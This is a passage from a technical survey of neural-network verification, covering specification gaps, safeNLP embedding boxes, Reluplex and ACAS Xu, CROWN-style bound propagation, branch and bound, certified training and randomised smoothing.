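but no formula says which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. This is the specification gap, and a more powerful verifier does not close it. Researchers instead verify something that they can write down, usually small neighbourhoods of known images or the images that a generative network produces.

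A neighbourhood proof applies to one image at a time. It doesn't show how the network classifies a pedestrian who does not closely resemble one in the collection. It also doesn't show that the label is right, since a network can give the same wrong label to every image near one it misclassifies. The changes it covers rarely happen on a road, where dusk or a turn of the camera alters many pixels substantially.

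The MetaRoom benchmark shows how difficult it is to cover even a realistic change. It uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to compute what a camera would see as it moves. For each pixel, it records the lowest and highest value during the movement, and X is the box of all images between those limits. The movements are minute, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The box contains every image the camera could take during the movement, but also a vast number it could not, because each pixel can vary independently. A counterexample may therefore be an image that no camera position would produce.

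A generative network avoids this problem by standing in for the camera. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator G receives a distance d and four numbers z that control the surroundings, and it produces an image of the road with a vehicle at that distance ahead. A second network D estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, although even the smaller images have 1,024 pixels. The specification is

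for all d near d₀ and all z in a small range, D(G(d, z)) is within δ of d₀.

Every input now has a meaning or at least a stated range. But the proof covers only images that G can produce, and nobody has shown that these include everything a real camera might see. If the training images contained no fog, G may never produce any. The generator and the distance estimator in this benchmark were also trained together, so the specification can hold even when both are wrong, for example if G draws the vehicle too close and D makes the opposite error.

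Another benchmark uses the same approach for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the environment. The verifier must prove that the controller's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. For the proof to apply to a real airport, those two numbers would have to capture every relevant variation in light, weather and tarmac.

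The monitors that Neema proposed for Assured Autonomy could help by detecting scenes unlike the generator's training data, but they would not show that the generator draws familiar scenes accurately. Proposals to prove systems safe against a "world model" of their surroundings have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

### Sentences as points in a box

Text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, because a sentence changes by whole letters or words. The safeNLP benchmark uses the method that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, developed for two safety tasks. One is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, since new laws require chatbots to disclose this. The other is to recognise medical questions, so that a chatbot can avoid giving harmful advice. The specification for one sentence comes about as follows:

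1. The researchers take a sentence from the class, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. A program makes variations of it with typing errors, or with missing, repeated or reordered words. A language model may also rephrase it.
3. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each version into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. In the benchmark, each sentence becomes a point in a 30-dimensional space.
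4. The researchers draw the smallest box around these points. In each dimension, it runs from the lowest value to the highest.
5. A verifier tries to prove that a small classifier, with 128 ReLU neurons and two outputs, assigns every point in the box to the right class.

In symbols, the specification is

for all x with minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ in every dimension j, f(x) = "asks about identity".

The tightest convex shape around the points would be more accurate than a box, but in 30 dimensions the computation to construct it grows with the 15th power of the number of points. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the axes so that the box fits more closely.

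Most points in the embedding space correspond to no sentence, so if the classifier fails at one of them, the verifier reports a violation that no user could cause. A successful proof may be just as uninformative, because the region it covers may contain few real sentences. Casadio and colleagues drew tiny cubes around the original sentences, and a verifier proved 89% of the cubes for the identity question and 98% of those for medical questions. But when they generated thousands of new variations of the same sentences, the cubes contained only 2% of the variations on the identity question and 0.09% of the medical ones (10 out of 11,209).

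Boxes around paraphrases do better, and the best ones contained 48% of the new variations on the identity question and 29% of the medical ones. These figures count every box, including those for which the proof failed. Even after training the classifiers to be robust, the proof succeeded for at most 45% of these boxes for the identity question and 88% for medical questions, so the share of sentences that a proof covers is probably lower, especially for the identity question. Because a program made the new variations from the original sentences, a question that a user words in a new way is more likely to fall outside the boxes. The classifier may still label a dangerous medical question outside all the boxes correctly, but no proof guarantees it.

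A box can also contain the wrong sentences. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is not a question about identity. If its point fell inside a verified box, the proof would guarantee that the classifier mislabels it. The researchers can reduce such errors by checking the paraphrases, but they have no exact definition of "same meaning" to check them against. For medical questions, they left out variations that add a "no" or "not", because "no pain when straightening knee" may not belong to the same class as the original complaint.

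The proof concerns only the small classifier. It takes for granted that Sentence-BERT, a far larger network, puts sentences with similar meanings close together.

### Honesty and harmlessness

There is no accepted formula for honesty or harmlessness. A specification needs a condition that a computer can evaluate from a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Whether a statement is true depends on the world, and whether a system is honest also depends on what it can be said to believe. Harm depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets an engineer put conditions on a network's hidden neurons, but someone would first have to show which neuron values correspond to honesty.

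Researchers have formalised parts of these properties. Casadio and colleagues describe 2020 work in which Welbl and others verified that a language classifier does not become more confident when someone deletes words from its input. This is part of what one would expect from an honest system, which should not be surer with less information. But a classifier can meet that condition and still be confidently wrong about the full sentence.

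The safeNLP benchmark replaces honesty about being a machine with the task of recognising when a user asks whether the system is one, and it treats one kind of harm in the same way. Its proposers, in a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, suggest using verified classifiers to filter the inputs to a larger system. When a filter recognises the identity question, ordinary software could send a fixed, truthful reply without consulting the language model. That would guarantee an honest answer to one question, provided that the user's wording falls inside a box on which a verifier has proved the classifier correct, and that it falls there for the right reason.

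## How a proof about a network is computed

A verifier works with a specification as a set of conditions on numbers, whether the specification concerns a chatbot or an aircraft. Exact methods check these conditions by working through the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. Bound propagation computes limits that the network's values cannot exceed, which is much faster but often can't determine whether the conditions hold. The strongest verifiers now combine the two approaches.

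A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how these methods work:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Let X be the square in which both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let P be the property f ≤ 2.5. The specification is true because f never exceeds 2 on this square, but some methods need more computation than others to prove it.

### Solving the cases exactly

As in the earlier proof about Bollig's network g, fixing the state of every neuron leaves a linear formula. Two neurons allow four patterns:

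| First neuron | Second neuron | f becomes | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

Finding the largest value in a row means solving a linear program, which maximises a linear formula under linear inequalities. The inequalities here are the input limits and the pattern's conditions, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 when the first neuron is active. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, solves such problems efficiently. None of the four values exceeds 2.5, so the specification holds.

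A network with 300 ReLU neurons allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these patterns never occur for any input, but a solver has to rule them out. Albarghouthi explains that a general-purpose solver treats each ReLU as an either-or choice and may run the simplex method once for every combination.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced an algorithm that puts off these choices for as long as possible. It gives each neuron two variables, the sum y that enters it and the value z that leaves it. The simplex method already lets variables stray outside their limits during the search and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex extends this tolerance to the neurons, so that z may temporarily differ from max(0, y). On the example, a search for an input with f ≥ 2.5 could go like this:

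1. Every variable starts at 0. Since f is too small, the algorithm raises z₁ to 2.5. The linear conditions now hold, but y₁ is still 0, so the first neuron's values do not match.
2. The algorithm tries to raise y₁ to 2.5 as well. But y₁ is x₁ + x₂, which cannot exceed 2. The first neuron can therefore contribute at most 2, and z₂ has to supply the other 0.5.
3. If y₁ is 2, both inputs must be 1, which makes y₂ zero. Now the second neuron's values do not match, and raising y₂ to 0.5 would push x₁ above its limit.
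4. When the repairs to one neuron reach a set number (five in the experiments), the algorithm splits the problem into a case where that neuron is active and one where it is inactive.

Often the repairs succeed and no split is necessary. Each split also narrows the ranges of other variables, and if a neuron's sum can no longer be negative, that neuron must be active. On the aircraft networks described below, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled the state of all the others. If the ranges contradict each other, the algorithm looks for the split that caused the contradiction and can undo several later splits at once.

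Reluplex was compared with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about these networks, with a four-hour limit. Four logic solvers answered at most two questions each. Gurobi, an optimisation program that represented each neuron's state with 0-or-1 variables, answered three. It was fast when it did not have to split the problem into cases, but otherwise timed out. Reluplex answered all eight questions, each within 93 seconds.

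The algorithm is sound and complete in theory, but the program used floating-point arithmetic to save time, which made its results less certain. It checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

### Why some problems stay hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is NP-complete, which means that a violation is quick to check once found, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

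The usual way to prove this is to translate another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. The translation needs only a few parts:

- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
- "Not p" becomes 1 − p.
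- The clause "p or q or r" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if none is.
- The output is the sum of all the clauses.

If the formula has n clauses, the network's output reaches n only if every clause is true. The specification "the output stays below n" is therefore false exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT fast.

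There is a complication, because network inputs are real numbers. Take the two clauses "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p", which cannot both be true. At p = 0.5 both expressions nevertheless equal 1, and the output reaches 2. The network needs extra neurons to rule out such values. Katz and colleagues added

s(p) = ReLU(ε − p) + ReLU(p − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and required s(p) to lie between 0 and ε. They stated that only values of p close to 0 or 1 pass this test, but at p = 0.5 both terms are zero, so it passes too. Requiring s(p) to equal ε does work, since this happens only at exactly 0 and 1.

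Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, confirmed that the problem is NP-complete but found flaws in both halves of the original proof. One was the trouble with values between 0 and 1. The other was in the argument by Katz and colleagues that a violation is quick to check because one can run the network on the input. They had not shown that the input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guessed which neurons are active. That leaves only a linear program, which has a solution of manageable length if it has any.

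They trace the difficulty to the ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem takes only polynomial time, however many inputs there are. Other simplifications of the network help much less. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even if the network has a single hidden layer and one output, and even if all weights and constants come from just three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

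These results concern the worst case. One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 consists of 100 networks made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers settled all of them. The organisers know which half of the formulas have solutions, so they can catch verifiers' mistakes.

### ACAS Xu

The aircraft networks that made Reluplex well known belong to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tells an aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. Its developers originally stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified avionics hardware. Neural networks can reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes, but they may give wrong advice between the points on which they were trained. Testers had previously run the system through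 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out such errors.

The advice depends on seven quantities. Five are inputs to a network: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two, the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), determine which of 45 networks is used. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The option with the lowest score becomes the advisory.

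Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 1, for example, covers every input with a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60. In all these situations, "clear of conflict" must score no more than 1,500. The table gives Reluplex's results and the time a current verifier takes:

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Total time, 2017 | Time per network, 2026 |
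|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 networks proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 1.1–2.8 s |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours | 0.5–25 s |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 hours | 0.5–3.3 s |
| 4. Intruder close ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 hours | typically 1 s |
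| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 proved | 5.4 hours | 3.2 s |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50 hours | 10.3 s |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – | 1.8 s |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 violated | 11 hours | 1.4 s |
| 9. Nearby intruder after a weak right: strong left | 1 proved | 28 hours | 2.1 s |
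| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 hours | 1.6 s |

The 2026 times are for PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA, and exclude about 7.5 seconds of start-up. PyRAT was one of three tools that settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in VNN-COMP 2026, where the limit was 116 seconds per problem. Ladner and colleagues number the problems without naming the properties, so the match between problems and properties relies on the order of the list, which fits the results. Reluplex took about ten days of computing in total for the problems it settled. PyRAT took well under ten minutes for the full set, partly because it ran on a machine with a GPU.

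Katz and colleagues found 35 counterexamples to property 2 but judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, turns out to be false, because in some situations the network advises a strong turn despite a large vertical separation.

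The two sets of results also seem to disagree about one network. Of the 36 networks that both studies tested for property 2, the 2026 verifiers proved it for two and Reluplex for only one. Rounding in Reluplex may be the cause. The competition also tests properties 3 and 4 on three networks that Katz and colleagues left out, which handle encounters at least 60 seconds before the loss of vertical separation. Both properties appear to fail on all three, which is unsurprising if the aircraft still has time to wait.

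How long a proof takes depends heavily on the set of inputs. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five points, and for one of them Reluplex needed 6 seconds when the inputs could change by up to 0.01 and about four hours when they could change by up to 0.1. Property 3 covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with the intruder within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. Each property concerns the network's advice, so a proof does not show that an aircraft following that advice avoids a collision.

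### Bounds in place of cases

The cheapest bounds are intervals of the kind that proved too loose for g, with a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. If a layer computes y = Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u, then

W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ y ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. In other words, the lower limit combines the lowest value of every input that has a positive weight with the highest value of every input that has a negative one. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0.

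In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. Each neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 2, which gives f ≤ 4, too weak to prove the bound of 2.5. The bound is loose because the interval calculation ignores that the two neurons share an input. The first neuron reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1, so both cannot reach 2 at once.

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps this connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If the sum y entering a neuron lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

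αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at y = l to u at y = u. The lower line passes through the origin. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is always active or always inactive, and the method can use its exact linear formula. Other functions, including those in the attention layers of language models, need different bounds.

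For both neurons in the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is y/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x₂ cancels, so the result is tighter than the interval bound, but it is still too loose to prove f ≤ 2.5.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with one of its lines and substitutes the formula for the previous layer, until only a linear function of the inputs is left. To bound the output from above, it uses the upper line for a neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line for one with a negative coefficient. Maximising a linear function over a box is easy, since each input is set to one end of its range. The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN first has to bound the neurons in all the earlier layers.

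CROWN fixes the slopes of the lower lines in advance. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts them, which can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the example also had to satisfy f ≥ −0.5. With a slope of 1 for both neurons, the lower lines add up to 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, too low to prove this. With a slope of 0 they add up to 0, so f ≥ 0, which proves the requirement. α-CROWN improves the slopes in small steps by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so the bound is still correct if α-CROWN stops early, only looser.

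### Branch and bound

No choice of slopes helps with f ≤ 2.5, because the calculation uses only the upper lines, and those have no adjustable slope. The verifier has to split the problem. Branch and bound means splitting it into cases, bounding each one, and splitting again wherever the bound is too loose. On the example, it takes two splits:

1. If the first neuron is inactive, it contributes 0. The second contributes at most 2, so f ≤ 2 and this case is proved.
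2. If the first neuron is active, it contributes exactly x₁ + x₂. With the upper line for the second neuron, the bound is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier therefore splits on the second neuron.
3. If the first neuron is active and the second inactive, f = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
4. If both are active, f = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

Three of these are final cases, compared with four patterns for the exact method. The saving is small here, but in a large network a bound that closes a case early can remove an enormous number of patterns. The number of splits also depends on the margin, since f ≤ 3 needs none and f ≤ 2.5 needs two.

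Every split adds a condition on the inputs, and a verifier that bounds each case over the whole square makes no use of it. This can be costly. Return to the requirement f ≥ −0.5, in the case where the first neuron is active. The lower line for the second neuron gives

f ≥ x₁ + x₂ + α(x₁ − x₂).

Over the whole square, the right-hand side falls to −2 for every allowed α. But this case contains only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. For those inputs, subtracting a non-negative multiple of x₁ + x₂ can only lower the right-hand side, so it remains a correct bound:

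f ≥ x₁ + x₂ + α(x₁ − x₂) − β(x₁ + x₂), for any β ≥ 0.

When α = 0 and β = 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, so f ≥ 0. The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way in optimisation to move a constraint into the formula.

α,β-CROWN is named after these two kinds of variable. The verifier won VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2024 and again in 2026. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that, because of the multipliers, it does not have to solve a separate linear program for each case. It bounds each case through a series of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for thousands of cases at once while adjusting all the α and β values together.

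The ACAS Xu problems show how much branching contributes. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN but never branches, proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties.

A verifier can also split the input ranges, which works well for networks with few inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu. Cutting the example's square into quarters at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 narrows the range of each sum enough for the linear bounds to succeed. They give f ≤ 2.5 on the two quarters where x₁ is positive and f ≤ 1 on the other two. When the input is an image with thousands of pixels, halving one pixel's range usually changes little, and halving every pixel's range produces far too many boxes.

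### Looseness and the convex barrier

Bounds tend to become looser as networks become deeper. Consider a network without ReLUs in which every layer replaces its two values with their sum and their difference. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the outputs after ten layers lie between −32 and 32. Interval bounds double at every layer and end at −1,024 and 1,024, which is 32 times too wide. CROWN gives the exact range here because every layer is linear. But each ReLU that can switch adds a gap between its bounding lines and its graph. Gaps in the early layers widen the ranges computed for later neurons, which makes the lines for those neurons looser too.

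Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a related effect on classifiers of handwritten digits. One of their methods uses intervals instead of CROWN to find the ranges of some neurons in the middle of the network. In a network with two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds matched CROWN's apart from rounding. With four layers, they differed by up to 5.6, and with six layers, by up to 792. All the bounds were still correct, but bounds that wide are of little use in a proof.

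Better optimisation can reduce the looseness only up to a limit, which researchers call the convex relaxation barrier. For a single neuron that can switch, the conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l) enclose a triangle. This is the smallest convex region, meaning one without dents, that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Any method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex region must therefore allow at least this triangle. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both sums in the example equal 1, so each neuron outputs 1. The triangles allow outputs of up to 1.5 each, or 3 in total, so no method of this kind can prove a bound below 3.

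Treating the two neurons together avoids the problem. At the four corners of the square, f equals x₁ + 1, and because f is convex, it cannot rise above that plane anywhere in the square. So f ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, without splitting. A large network has far too many groups of neurons to treat them all this way, so α,β-CROWN adds selected inequalities, called cutting planes, that link several neurons. It derives some of them from combinations of neuron states that the search has already ruled out.

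Where such inequalities are not enough, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. To prove property 1 for 41 ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰, but still needed more than four days of computing. The difficulty depends on how many neurons can switch within the allowed inputs. Some training methods reduce that number. Adding neurons can increase it without changing what the network computes. For example, a pair of neurons may only pass a value on unchanged, as in Bollig's first network, but it still adds work for the verifier. According to Ladner and colleagues, the Relusplitter benchmark in VNN-COMP rewrites networks into equivalent ones with more neurons that can switch, because many older problems had become too easy.

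### Memory

Running thousands of cases in parallel saves time but requires more memory. In the standard version of α,β-CROWN, the network's weights and the matrices of its linear bounds have to fit on one GPU. The weights alone take up about 4 gigabytes for a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to remove this limit with two techniques for training large models on several GPUs, and tested both on two GPUs.

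Tensor parallelism divides the weights and the bound matrices between the GPUs. On a network with one layer of this size, it lowered peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU, close to the ideal half. However, the method falls back on intervals in the middle of deeper networks, so its bounds loosen quickly as layers are added.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage of the weights. Each GPU collects a layer's missing weights before calculating with it and deletes them afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, and the bounds were identical to the last bit. For networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%, and memory use before the calculation began fell by 82% to 90%. Since two GPUs can save only half of the weight storage, the authors attribute the rest to temporary data that the sharded version avoids creating.

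These savings apply to bound propagation without branching. Once α,β-CROWN starts to split the problem into cases, the weights account for little of the memory use. Each case needs its own slope for every neuron and every output condition, because the best slopes differ between cases. For a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, the weights take up about 1.5 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes when the program handled 4,096 cases at a time. Dividing the weights between GPUs saved no memory and added about 4 megabytes of overhead. With batches of 512 cases, peak memory was about 212 megabytes, so a user can save memory by handling fewer cases at once, although less of the work then runs in parallel.

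An early run seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for sharding during branching, but this disappeared when the researchers made both versions process the same number of cases. In a larger image classifier, the slopes again took up far more memory than the weights, at more than 4 gigabytes compared with about 95 megabytes. The sharded version proved a property of this network without branching, but needed slightly more memory than a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore propose dividing the slopes between GPUs, which they have not yet tested.

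## Making networks easier to certify

Researchers can train a network whose weights keep the bounds tight, rather than build a stronger verifier. They can also leave the network unchanged and use it inside a voting procedure with its own robustness guarantee. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and with proven robustness at a stated radius.

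### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the correct label's score is too low. To make a network robust, training should lower the worst loss anywhere near each training image x with label y:

max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every position i.

Finding this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so training has to use a substitute. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe one on either side of the true value:

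adversarial loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

Adversarial training uses the loss at a bad input found by an attack algorithm. The algorithm may have missed a worse input, so a stronger attack can still fool the network. Certified training instead uses bound propagation to compute, for each wrong label, a lower limit on the correct label's lead in score over all inputs within the radius. The verified loss is what the loss would be if every lead shrank to its lower limit at once. If all these limits are positive, no input within the radius can change the label, which proves the network is robust for that image.

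Most certified training uses interval bounds, whose width depends on the weights. If the inputs to a layer can vary by r in either direction, its outputs can vary by |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Training can therefore adjust the weights to narrow these intervals as well as to fit the labels.

To see why this helps, suppose one layer makes two copies of an input x and the next computes 3x − 2x, which equals x. If x can vary by ε, so can the output, but interval bounds give a variation of 5ε because they add 3ε and 2ε. With weights of 1 and 0 in place of 3 and −2, the output is the same and the bound is ε. The ordinary loss is equal for both networks, but the verified loss favours the second. The verified loss also tends to fall when a neuron stays inactive for the whole ball, because such a neuron passes on no variation. Branch and bound then has one fewer neuron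 to split.

Kaulen and colleagues note that training with intervals currently gives better results than training with tighter bounds, which is surprising. It does need careful handling. The original method, from 2019, began with the ordinary loss and increased ε over hundreds of passes through the training data. Two newer methods mix in attacks. MTL-IBP minimises

α × verified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss,

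and SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an input that an attack has found. SABR's loss is not a true upper limit, so a low value proves nothing. This does not make the final certificates unsound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

### What certified training achieves

For VNN-COMP 2026, Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. CIFAR-10 is a collection of photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 pixels and 200 categories. α,β-CROWN tried to prove robustness for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

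| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

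Ordinary training gives better accuracy on unaltered images. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) derives a statistical upper bound of 12.4% on the CIFAR-10 error of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Its accuracy is therefore at least 87.6%, and probably higher, because such bounds leave a margin. The standard CNN-7 is at least 4 percentage points less accurate at a radius of 2/255 and at least 30 points less accurate at 8/255, although part of the gap may come from the difference in architecture. At 8/255, which is about 3% of the brightness range, getting a proof for roughly one image in three requires accepting a classifier that mislabels more than four in ten unaltered images.

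Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and these alone used about 830 hours of computing. Almost half of the timeouts came from the wide network at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is lower than the narrower network's, but it may be harder to verify rather than less robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%.

Kaulen and colleagues also question how much the field has progressed. Researchers usually publish results for one setting of a method, with one balance between standard and certified accuracy, so a new method can look better because its developers tuned it more carefully. The team searched automatically for good settings, running 300 trials per method on each benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP, a method from 2019, gained almost 6 percentage points of standard accuracy over its best published results.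 At 8/255, all the methods, including CROWN-IBP, performed about equally. The gains at smaller radii are real, but the team concludes that progress at larger radii has stalled.

Many published figures are also too high because researchers commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use to report results. Kaulen and colleagues did this too, to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for choosing the settings, the results were always worse. The same practice may have inflated the figures in the table.

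Two methods from 2026 use distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, called the teacher. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the teacher is a network that resists known attacks but has no certificate. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in every setting tested, though the earlier distillation method usually keeps higher standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks designed so that their outputs cannot change quickly hold the record, ahead of both distillation methods.

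A Lipschitz-bounded network limits how much its scores can change when the input moves. If no score can change by more than the distance the input moves, and the top score leads the runner-up by m, then the label stays the same for every input within a distance of m/2. Computing this certificate takes a single run of the network, without splitting any neuron into cases. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with a billion parameters, far larger than branch and bound can handle.

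*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) cites 78.1% as the best certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 66.04% in the table because the two radii measure change differently. The 0.141 is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows one of an image's 3,072 values to change by 36 brightness levels, or all of them by about two thirds of a level each. The table's radius of 2/255 allows every value to change by two levels at once.

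### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes how a system uses a classifier f. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. This defines a new, smoothed classifier, which *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) writes in essentially this form:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

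The noise in each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, then g returns the same label for every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula follows from considering the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes:

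1. An attacker moves the input by a distance r in some direction. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it.
2. The classifier f assigns the winning label to some region that contains a share p of the original cloud. The worst case is a region that loses as much as possible when the cloud moves. Points further along in the direction of the attack become relatively more likely after the move, so the worst region leaves those out. It ends at a flat boundary, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input in the direction of the attack.
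3. After the move, a noisy copy falls inside this region if r plus the noise in that direction is at most σΦ⁻¹(p). The probability of this is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
4. The label keeps its majority as long as this probability exceeds one half, which means as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so R is about 0.64. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, credit the guarantee to Cohen and colleagues (2019) and give a version that also uses the probability of the second most common label.

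In practice, nobody can compute the winning label's exact probability for a large network. The system has to estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies and use a lower confidence bound as p. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, a label needs roughly 9,100 votes for a bound of 0.9. Even a unanimous vote does not show that the probability is 1. If the true probability is p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound after a unanimous vote is the solution of pⁿ = 0.001. This caps the radius:

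| Noisy copies | Lower bound p if all agree | Largest possible R for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

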